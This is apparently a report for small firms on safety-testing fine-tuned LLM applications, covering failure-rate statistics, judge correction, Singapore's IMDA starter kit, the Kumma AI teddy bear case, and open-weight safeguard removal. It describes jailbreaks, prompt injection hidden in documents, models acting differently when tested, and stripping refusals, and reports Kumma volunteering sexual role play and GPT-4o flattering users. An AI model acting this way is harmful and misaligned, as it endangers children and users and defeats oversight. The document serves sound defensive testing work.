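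The pair run the 690 public prompts through each model three times and the clinic notes once, which gives 4,740 answers. If an answer averages 400 tokens and the GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second, generating them takes about half an hour. Renting the GPU for twelve hours leaves plenty of time for setup, judging and failed runs. The rental costs about $25, far less than the pair's own 80 hours of work.

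Both models get the same system prompt and settings, which matter more than one might expect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on two sets of harmless instructions. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with either 73% or 82% of SORRY-Bench requests, depending on the seed.

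Fraser and colleagues also got different results when they tested the same finished model repeatedly. In one run it refused to insult Asian students and criticised the request, and in another it wrote the insults. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased average compliance in the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. The pair should therefore test the exact weights and temperature that the clinic will use. If they retrain the model, even on the same data, they need to test it again.

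How many times to repeat each prompt depends on the budget. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that single runs of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority result of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. With three runs per prompt, agreement rose to 95%. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need to repeat prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Gemma model still failed about 5.5% of the time at that setting.

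Measuring how often one particular prompt fails takes more work, because such estimates settle only after about 20 to 50 runs, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). The pair can save these repeated runs for the few prompts that worry them most. For the clinic notes, they gain more from writing a new note than from rerunning an old one, because they want to know how the model handles the variety of real patients.

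A firm that fine-tunes through an API has less control. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for $17 to $38 per model. It became less likely to comply with harmful requests, probably because OpenAI had added its own safety measures. OpenAI also flagged their account partway through the experiment, almost certainly because of the benchmark's questions about political persuasion. A small firm that depends on such an account should read the provider's rules before sending hundreds of harmful prompts.

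### What zero failures in 300 letters means

To check for privacy leaks, the pair write a short script that searches the 300 letters for names, dates and addresses that were not in the notes. It finds none. This doesn't mean that the model never leaks. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent letters is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

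$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 letters, the upper limit is about 1%, so at 500 letters a month the result is compatible with as many as five leaks a month. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of 300 letters would find no leaks 74% of the time.

Kaur calculates how many prompts a test needs so that a model with a given failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The test needs 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A small test can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

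The calculation also assumes that the letters are independent, which is doubtful if the pair wrote 30 basic cases and varied each one ten times. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of variations per case and $\rho$ is how strongly their results correlate. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 notes are worth only about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result less reassuring. The same applies to repeats, since running 100 prompts three times is not the same as testing 300 prompts.

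The limit also applies only to letters like those in the test. If real nurses write shorter notes or make more typing mistakes, the true rate could be higher. The script would also miss a letter that describes another patient's illness without naming that patient.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Wrong medical details are harder to find with a script, so the pair give a judge model the notes and the finished letter and ask whether the letter changes or invents any medical detail. The judge model flags 24 of the 300 letters, or 8%.

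Some of these flags will be false alarms, and the judge will also have missed some faults. To measure both errors, the pair check a separate set of 200 letters by hand, 40 faulty and 160 sound. They make some of the faulty ones by changing a dose in a good letter. The judge flags 36 of the 40 faulty letters, a sensitivity of 90%, and passes 152 of the 160 sound ones, a specificity of 95%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978 and is also common in epidemiology, where it serves to estimate how widespread a disease is from an imperfect test. The flagged letters consist of faulty ones that the judge caught and sound ones that it flagged by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

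$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 3.5\%$$

More than half of the 24 flags are therefore probably false alarms. This is typical when faults are rare, because even a small error rate on the many letters without faults produces more flags than the few real faults do.

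The corrected figure is still very uncertain. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 9%. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. If it were 92% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak judge makes the uncertainty much worse, because the variance grows with the inverse square of the denominator in the formula. A judge with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity would make the variance about 4.5 times as large as with the pair's judge.

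For a test this small, the pair would do better to read all 300 letters. At two minutes each, this takes ten hours, only a few more than checking the 200 calibration letters. If they find 11 faulty letters, a rate of 3.7%, the confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 6.5%, about half as wide as before. The correction becomes worthwhile with thousands of letters, too many for the pair to read.

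### How the judge and the benchmark can change the result

The harmful requests from SORRY-Bench need a different judge, one that decides whether an answer helps with the request. SORRY-Bench provides a Mistral model trained for this on 2,640 hand-labelled examples. It agrees well with human raters, scoring 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But a judge that works well on ordinary chat models may misjudge answers from a fine-tuned one.

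Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, ran their experiments on a single rented A100, which a small firm could afford. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets: general instructions, school maths, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes/no questions about a text. They tried four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset, making 80 training runs, and tested the models after each of five passes through the data.

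The test had 1,840 safety questions from four sources. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. By this measure, training on multiple-choice questions had made some models give unsafe answers much more often. The share of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 49% in the most accurate version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 7% to 36% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

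Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that many were nonsense. The models had learned to answer everything, including safety questions, with a single letter or word. One Llama model, trained on yes/no questions, replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. Llama Guard, the judge, labelled many such answers unsafe, probably because its training data contained nothing like them. These labels reflected the models' lost ability to hold a conversation rather than a loss of safety.

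The choice of judge also mattered when the answers made sense. As the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general instructions, Llama Guard classified fewer of its answers as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench judge classified more of them as compliant. Testers who relied on different judges would have drawn opposite conclusions. The judges measure different things, since a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing and still give a harmless answer.

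Changing the questions had a similar effect. After training on school maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the base model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 clearly harmful requests. *ASSERT* (2026) also found that rerunning a fixed test changed the results by only a few points. Replacing the judge most consistently caused larger changes, although it made little difference for one of the four topics.

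Even the effect of longer training is unclear. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rose or stayed level with each further pass through the data, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually worsened during the first two passes and then improved. The pair can't resolve this disagreement, but they can test the final version of their model, which is the only one the clinic will use.

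A model trained on letters could have a problem like the "FALSE" one. If asked how to pick a lock, it might reply "Dear Mrs Jones, thank you for attending your appointment." The pair should read 50 answers from each model before trusting any score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a reference language model. They used GPT-2, which is small enough to run on almost any computer. If perplexity jumps after fine-tuning, the answers may be incoherent. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the task. For the clinic, this would mean asking for a letter that threatens a patient, as well as asking how to threaten someone.

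### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

For each of the 440 harmful requests, the pair now have three answers from each model, and they count the majority verdict. The judge gives the two models different verdicts on 40 requests. The pair read all 240 answers to these requests, which takes about two hours, and correct the judge's mistakes. The final counts are:

| | Fine-tuned model refuses | Fine-tuned model complies |
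|---|---|---|
| **Base model refuses** | 391 | 17 |
| **Base model complies** | 2 | 30 |

The base model complied with 32 requests (7.3%) and the fine-tuned model with 47 (10.7%). To find out whether this could be chance, the pair can ignore the 421 requests on which the models behaved alike. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of the other 19 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2, in either direction, is

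$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 19 + 171}{2^{19}} \approx 0.0007$$

There are 1, 19 and 171 ways to get zero, one and two heads, respectively, in 19 tosses. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, and the model has failed the third limit.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the test much more sensitive. If the pair had compared 7.3% with 10.7% as though they came from two separate sets of 440 prompts, $p$ would have been about 0.08, which most researchers would call inconclusive. Kaur calculates that with separate sets, a tester would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

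The pair should look at what the 17 requests were, because a small $p$ doesn't show that the change matters. SORRY-Bench includes requests for insults and fake news as well as for medical advice that a chatbot isn't qualified to give. The clinic would have more reason to worry if most of the new failures involved medical advice than if they involved insults. The result also applies only to these weights, since a second model trained with a different random seed could do better or worse.

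### Deciding what to do

By Thursday evening, the pair have found no leaks, but 11 of the 300 letters are faulty and the model's refusals are weaker. Over-refusal hasn't changed. A 3.7% fault rate would give the clinic about 18 faulty drafts a month. If the nurse catches nine out of ten, about two a month would still reach patients. The limit is one, so the pair can't launch the model as it is.

They can fix the medical details without more training. Ordinary software can copy doses and test results from the clinic's records into the letter, so that the model only writes the text around them. To keep the number of faulty letters that reach patients to at most one a month, the nurse can receive at most ten faulty drafts, or 2% of 500. By the $3/n$ rule, the next test therefore needs 150 letters without a fault. The pair should write new notes for this test, because the old ones would mainly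 show that they had fixed the faults they already knew about. Writing 150 notes and reading the letters takes about 12 hours, which two people can manage on Friday.

The assumption about the nurse also needs testing, because people may check less carefully after seeing a hundred good letters in a row. The pair could add 20 letters with deliberate mistakes to the nurse's pile and count how many the nurse catches. They would need the clinic's agreement and a safeguard against posting those letters.

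The cheapest way to deal with the weaker refusals is to limit what users can ask. Only clinic staff can log in, and a form with fixed fields can replace the free text box. This makes misuse harder, but it doesn't fix the model itself, so the pair shouldn't publish the weights.

SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested, could repair part of the damage without further training. It compares the maker's raw model with its chat version to find the direction in which safety training moved the weights. Where the LoRA update departs too far from that direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along it. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school maths, one version reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. But after training on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and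 gave more harmful answers, 6.7% instead of 3.6%. If the pair use SafeLoRA, they have to repeat the whole test.

Finally, the pair write the clinic a one-page summary listing the number of prompts, failures and repeats, the judge they used, and the upper limit on each failure rate. This would be better than much of what large companies publish. In nine public documents from developers of the most advanced models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact figures for both failures and total.

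### What the test misses

This week's work could miss five kinds of failure. The table gives rough estimates of the pair's cost to look for each, assuming an A100 at $2.09 an hour.

| Failure | Possible remedy | GPU cost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in long conversations | 50 scripted conversations of ten turns each, with both models | Under $5 | 2 days |
| A harm in 1 of 1,000 letters | 3,000 machine-written notes, with a judge | About $1 | 1 to 2 days |
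| A harm in 1 of 10,000 letters | 30,000 machine-written notes, with a judge | About $7 | Over a week |
| Harmful use of tools | A simulated mailbox and patient database | Under $10 | 1 week or more |
| Different behaviour during tests | The same requests with and without signs of a test | Under $5 | Half a day |

Every prompt in the pair's test is a single message, so the test doesn't cover users who rephrase a refused request or start with something innocent and work up to it. This matters little if the clinic uses a form that produces one letter at a time, but it would matter a great deal for a chatbot. Inspect has built-in support for longer dialogues, so most of the work would be writing realistic conversations and reading the results.

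For rare harms, the GPU is again the cheapest part of testing. 30,000 notes are too many to write by hand, and if a language model writes them, many will be near copies, which makes the test less informative. A judge with 95% specificity would also raise about 1,500 false alarms, which would take 50 hours to read. For the rarest harms, it makes more sense to keep the nurse's check permanently and record every correction, which tests the model on the clinic's own letters.

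Skilled attackers can sometimes find in an afternoon what thousands of fixed prompts would miss. Kaur's illustrative example is an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts. But the tester has to know how often the campaign works on a model that is definitely unsafe. The pair can get a rough estimate by attacking a public model whose maker has removed its refusals. If they can't make even that model misbehave, their failure to break their own model is very weak evidence that it is safe.

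The letter model only writes text, so its mistakes reach a patient only if the nurse signs the letter. If the clinic later let it send emails or look up records, a hidden instruction in a patient's message could make it send private data to a stranger. Inspect can test models that use tools, and garak has a probe for agents, but someone would first have to build a safe imitation of the clinic's systems. Some of the ready-made agent tests need up to 32 gigabytes of RAM and 65 gigabytes of extra disk space.

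A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better in tests than in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of this ability in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured how well a model's internal activity separates test prompts from ordinary ones, and found a stronger signal in larger models. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because these didn't follow the trend. The signal doesn't show that a model behaves differently when tested. The study took about 30 hours on a newer GPU, which would cost about $160 at Runpod's current price, but it requires expertise that most small firms lack.

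A simpler test is for the pair to hide 50 of the harmful requests in realistic clinic notes and run them with and without an added line that announces a safety test. If the model refuses more often with that line, the pair should give less weight to its refusals on SORRY-Bench, where most prompts are easy to recognise as a test.

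## Testing the finished product: Singapore's starter kit and the Kumma toy bear

Many small firms that build on language models never change the weights. The pharmacy startup is one of them, so comparing a fine-tune with its base model would not help it. Its customers use an application made up of the model, the system prompt, any documents the software looks up, and the filters that screen questions and answers. A change to any of these can change what the customer reads.

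In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) argue for testing the whole application. Most of them work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. They cite studies in which small changes to a system prompt made a model less safe. Another study found the same effect with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. An application can also be safer than its model. If the startup's filter blocks every question about drug interactions, the model's mistakes on that subject never reach a customer. Benchmarks that test only the model miss both kinds of effect.

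What counts as a failure also depends on the product. Goh and colleagues write that for a maker of aerospace parts, a wrong technical detail is dangerous and hateful content is a minor concern, while the reverse is true for a companion chatbot. They also describe a shop's refund chatbot that answers a message about self-harm safely and kindly. A general-purpose judge model would probably pass that answer, but the shop may not want its chatbot to discuss self-harm at all.

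### GovTech's test of two chatbots

GovTech first listed the risks that matter to a government agency: undesirable content such as hate speech, unqualified legal, financial or medical advice, and political content that would make the public service look partisan. Goh and colleagues recommend splitting a category further only if the parts need different remedies. They also skip tests that don't suit a product, so a chatbot that teaches biology doesn't have to refuse medical questions.

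The team then collected 1,600 basic prompts and pasted them into standard jailbreaks to make another 33,600. They wrote some prompts in Singlish, the local form of English, because a model trained mostly on Western text may not recognise a Singaporean insult or drug name. They used software to send the prompts to each application as a user would, and assessed only the answers. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not.

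GovTech ran this test on two public chatbots before their launch. Goh and colleagues report that it exposed risks early enough for the developers to address them, but they don't publish the scores or the hours the work took, so it is hard to tell how much of the effort was worthwhile. They wanted only a rough measure of how well an application withstands simple attacks from an ordinary or reasonably knowledgeable user, and they left multi-turn conversations to future work.

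### What the starter kit asks for

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, gives private firms similar advice. Its 2025 draft covered four risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, and was open for comment until late June. The latest version, IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), came out in January and adds bias in decision making.

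| Risk | What the tester checks | Example for the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Correct answers within the product's subject, and no answers outside it | Gives the right dose, declines to discuss tax |
| Bias in decision making | Whether results differ between groups, or when only a person's group changes | Refers men and women with the same symptoms equally often |
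| Undesirable content | What harmful content appears, how easily, and whether harmless requests still work | Doesn't encourage an overdose, but explains the warning signs |
| Data leakage | Whether private information comes out | Doesn't reveal another customer's prescriptions |
| Adversarial prompts | Whether attacks override the safeguards, including ones hidden in documents | Ignores instructions hidden in an uploaded leaflet |

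A firm first decides which of these risks apply. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, did this with help from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte. Its biggest concern was wrong emissions figures, followed by users manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions, and leaks of clients' data. A three-person firm could make such a list in a morning and would avoid days of irrelevant testing.

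The firm then sets its pass marks. IMDA recommends allowing no failures linked to severe or irreversible harm, such as sexual content involving children, and fixing and retesting the product until there are none. For lesser harms, the firm can compare its product with a human worker, a rival product, an earlier version or the base model. GovTech's testing service, Litmus, passes an application by default if 95% of its answers are safe. That would allow 80 unsafe answers to 1,600 prompts, so the firm must still investigate even a single serious failure, whatever the overall score.

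Most of the tests treat the product as a black box. If the results are bad, the tester examines the parts, for example by switching off a filter to see what difference it makes. For high-stakes products, IMDA recommends examining the parts even when the results are good, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, a chatbot's search may find the wrong document, but the model may still answer correctly from what it learned in training.

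IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. Moonshot, a free tool similar to Inspect, runs the tests. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user enters a password-like key for the application and another for the judge model, chooses the number of prompts, and gets a grade from A to E.

By the $3/n$ rule, a system that passes all 50 test prompts could still have a failure rate of about 6%. IMDA's figure for detecting rare faults is far too low. A footnote in the kit gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that many prompts would have only a 63% chance of showing even one such failure. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. IMDA does say that brute-force testing may be impractical for such faults, and the correct figure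 strengthens that point.

IMDA recommends red teaming to find rare faults and test conversations. In red teaming, people or software probe a product and adapt to its answers. Fixed prompts are poorly suited to conversations because each user message depends on the product's previous reply. One suggested measure is the number of turns before the first unsafe answer.

### The assurance pilot

Much of the advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025 (Frontier Enterprise, *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps*, 2025). The pilot paired firms that had a product with firms that sell testing, and more than 30 companies took part.

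Changi Airport worked with Prism Eval on AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions. In six areas, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities, Prism Eval's software wrote an attack, had a judge model score the reply, and used the score to write a better attack. Another tester, Asenion, examined Mind Interview's tool for screening job applicants. Asenion used profiles that differed in demographics but not in answer quality, and checked whether any group's success rate fell below 80% of the reference group's, the threshold in a common American rule of thumb for discrimination.

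IMDA's summary of the Changi test describes the method but gives no failure rate or cost. It gives more detail on an exercise in late 2024, in which experts from nine Asian countries tested models in their own languages. They found that cultural stereotypes were fairly common in answers to everyday questions as well as to hostile prompts. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in caregiving situations. A firm that tests only with hostile prompts could miss the stereotypes that appear in everyday use.

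The pilot shows that firms can test finished products, but it is weaker evidence that a small firm can do so alone, because each product had a specialist partner. Even specialists may test the underlying model instead of the application, and the AI Verify Foundation requires testing firms in the programme that followed the pilot to be able to tell the two kinds of test apart.

### How testers talked to Kumma

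Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by FoloToy, a small company based in Singapore. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw and speaks, and a language model on the internet generates the reply. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested the bear for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, and reported the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose another model on a website.

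The researchers bought three other toys for comparison. One, Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough for a full test. The other two were Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, and Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, unrelated to the AI model of the same name. The researchers asked Kumma, Miko 3 and Grok about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

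In short exchanges, Kumma did somewhat worse than its rivals. When asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and added that an adult should help. It also said where to find pills, matches and plastic bags. When asked what cocaine is, it called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something more cheerful. Miko 3 and Grok avoided answering most such questions, although Miko 3 did tell a supposed five-year-old where to look for matches.

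Murray and colleagues got detailed, step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when the bear was running on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, though news reports often blame OpenAI's model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear told them where matches are kept. The bear's answers therefore depended on a setting that any parent could change.

The worst answers came in long conversations, and these did come from GPT-4o. In one, a tester talked about a children's cartoon and ideas for a date, then mentioned having heard of "kink". Kumma explained the idea, listed several kinds on request, and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In conversations of up to an hour, it described sex positions and sexual role play. Kumma itself brought up role-play scenarios involving teachers and students or parents and children.

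A chatbot normally rereads the conversation before each reply, so earlier answers on a subject can make the next one look like a natural continuation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025, in a statement that Murray and colleagues quote, that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. Miko 3 avoided the problem by accident, because it retained almost nothing between messages. Grok kept to its limits even in long conversations. It discussed Norse warriors but wouldn't give them weapons.

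Murray and colleagues present their transcripts as a sample and give no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether long conversations went wrong half the time or one time in twenty.

### What OpenAI and FoloToy did

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out. A spokesperson told NPR that the toy maker had violated its policies (Michigan Public, 2025). OpenAI's rules require developers to keep minors safe and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025).

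PIRG later said that FoloToy had changed the toy after an internal safety audit, as Combs (2025) reported for *The National*. It remains unclear whether the changed bear would behave safely through an hour of conversation. The company's own audit can't show this unless someone repeats the long conversations and publishes the results. In December, two US senators wrote to FoloToy and five other makers of AI toys, including Mattel, according to the children's advocacy nonprofit Fairplay (2026).

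The suspension shows how much power a model's supplier has over a small customer. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to its models overnight, faster than most regulators could act. But it did so only after PIRG, a consumer group, had bought the toy and published transcripts. OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations and gives developers tools to detect harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers are required to use those tools, or whether they do.

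Suppliers also ask developers for little information at sign-up. PIRG later tried signing up as a developer with five companies. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI wanted basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, and that only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models. PIRG built simulated teddy bears in less than 15 minutes on three platforms, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (2026).

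A toy maker could easily lie when answering a question on a form, but the question would prompt an honest one to think about children before building anything. It would do less about firms that access a model indirectly. When PIRG found problems with a toy from another company, Alilo, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the firm and was investigating whether the toy used its models. A supplier can also withdraw only its own model, so cutting off GPT-4o does nothing about a bear that can switch to Mistral Large.

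A small firm therefore can't treat its supplier's checks as a safety assessment. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, so its tests of GPT-4o were no evidence that the model was fit for a toy. IMDA suggests that a product should be at least as safe as its base model, but that standard would have been too low for Kumma.

### Which tests would have caught the faults

The table applies the kit to Kumma. The hours are rough estimates for one person testing one model.

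| Part of the kit | What it would probably have found | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks and limits | No faults, but it would have put children and sexual content on the test plan | 3 hours |
| Questions outside the product's subject | That the bear discusses adult topics at all | 4 hours |
| Bias in decision making | Nothing relevant, since the bear makes no decisions about people | None |
| Harmful content, single questions | Directions to knives, pills and matches | 8 hours |
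| Harmful content, long conversations | The sexual conversations | 16 hours |
| Helpfulness | No faults, but it would show whether a repair had made the bear useless | 4 hours |
| Data leakage | Probably nothing about the harmful answers | 4 hours |
| Adversarial prompts | Perhaps some sexual content, through tricks that few small children would use | 8 hours |
| Tests of filters | Whether a missing or weak filter let the answers through | 8 hours |

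The quickest useful test is to ask the toy 50 questions that a child might ask about the house, the body and things on television, three times each. At a minute each, the 150 answers take two and a half hours. Writing the questions and judging the answers takes the rest of the day. Kumma gave the knives answer in reply to a single plain question, so this test would very likely have caught it.

A general-purpose judge model would probably mark "the knives are in the kitchen drawer" as a safe answer, because telling an adult this is harmless. The tester needs a rule written for the toy, for example that any directions to a dangerous object count as a failure, even if the bear also tells the child to ask an adult. IMDA points to MinorBench, a free GovTech benchmark of unsuitable questions from children, which suits a toy much better than the usual collections of criminal requests.

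Testing Kumma with single questions would probably have missed the worst of the sexual content. In short exchanges, the bear usually gave some information and then changed the subject, which a lenient judge might pass. GovTech's 35,200 prompts contain no conversations, so a toy maker could have run all of them without learning how the bear behaved over an hour of talk.

Finding that out requires human testers. Twenty half-hour conversations take ten hours, and reading the transcripts might take another six. If one in ten such conversations went wrong, twenty would have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. The testers should start with subjects a child would raise, move gradually towards each item on the list of harms, and follow up on whatever the bear brings up. They need no technical skill, but IMDA warns that the material can be distressing and recommends limiting each person's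 exposure.

Together, the single questions and the long conversations take 24 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs $1,200, about the price of twelve bears. Computing would add a few dollars. The total doesn't include fixing the faults and testing again, which could easily double it.

FoloToy would also have had to repeat the work for every model that a parent could select, so removing the choice would be less work. A filter that checks each answer on its own would help with long conversations too, because the length of a conversation doesn't change how explicit an answer is. The bear could also forget the conversation every few minutes, though that would make it a duller companion.

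Any of these repairs could make the toy too cautious. Spichak (2026) describes a five-year-old who told an AI toy "I love you" and got a reminder to keep to the guidelines. IMDA's helpfulness test is meant to catch this kind of answer, and for a toy it might use 30 ordinary things that children say.

### Whether this is hindsight

Designing a test is easy after reading the transcripts. FoloToy could not have used the final kit, which appeared two months after PIRG's report, though the May 2025 draft already covered undesirable content. The testers were adults who kept returning to sexual subjects, and Murray and colleagues admit that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. A toy maker with a few days for testing might reasonably have spent them on swearing, violence or strangers' addresses, and might not have thought to test for "kink".

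This is a good defence against the charge that FoloToy should have predicted those particular conversations, but it doesn't excuse the knives answer, which took one ordinary question. A tester also didn't need to think of the exact word, because sexual content is a standard category in lists of AI harms and the bear did most of the escalating itself. Kumma also gave tips on being "a good kisser", and an older child might well ask about a school crush.

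The comparison with the other toys is stronger evidence. Murray and colleagues asked all three toys the same kinds of questions, and only Kumma became sexually explicit. If their method could make any toy fail, Curio's rocket, Grok, should have failed too. Grok sold for the same $99, and Curio tells parents in its app that its toys don't discuss adult themes. So at least one competitor had foreseen the problem and largely dealt with it at that price.

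R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, said in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* that diligent companies could easily have spotted many of the faults. She has an interest in saying so, but later results support her. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews products for families, tested other AI toys and judged 27% of their answers unsuitable for children. At that rate, ten similar questions would have a 96% chance of producing at least one unsuitable answer. The testers chose sensitive subjects, so the rate in ordinary play is probably lower, but a toy maker could have tested the same subjects.

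Under IMDA's guidance, the assessment depends on who is likely to use a product, and harm to minors counts as more severe. The assessment would therefore be the same even though FoloToy gave no age range for the bear and might argue that it never said the bear was for small children. An age label might not have helped either, since Common Sense Media found cuddly AI toys labelled 13+ whose advertisements showed children aged three to eight.

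## Releasing modified weights to the public

After PIRG's report, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access and FoloToy changed the bear. Someone who publishes model weights can't rely on fixes like these, because they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The assessment therefore has to come before the release and cover what other people might turn the model into.

### Why publication changes the assessment

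*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. The model had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

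The publisher also can't watch how people use the model, and will hear about misuse only if somebody reports it.

Finally, other people can remove the safeguards. They can drop the system prompt and any filters, and they can undo the model's trained refusals by training it further or editing its weights directly. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

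*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary users don't need the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because one capable team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. Most users will never strip a model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many lack the skill or the incentive, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

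A refusal test is still worth running before publication, because most people will use the model unmodified and even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. But for severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, the publisher should assume the refusals will disappear and assess what the model can do without them.

### How much ability the safeguards hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built free software to measure this. It tests a model, removes the safeguards and tests it again. One test uses open-ended dangerous requests to find how often the model complies. Another uses WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are mostly harmless in themselves, but a model that could help build a weapon would probably do well on them. The toolkit multiplies the two results:

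$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

The safety gap is the difference between this number before and after removal.

In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise by about 0.50 in the smallest and 0.77 in the largest.

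That comparison understates the large model's advantage, because random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, the small model scores about 40% and the large one about 80%.

With safeguards in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen no sign that the larger ones were more dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One of their two methods for removing safeguards barely changed the quality of ordinary answers, so an attacker doesn't necessarily end up with a worse model.

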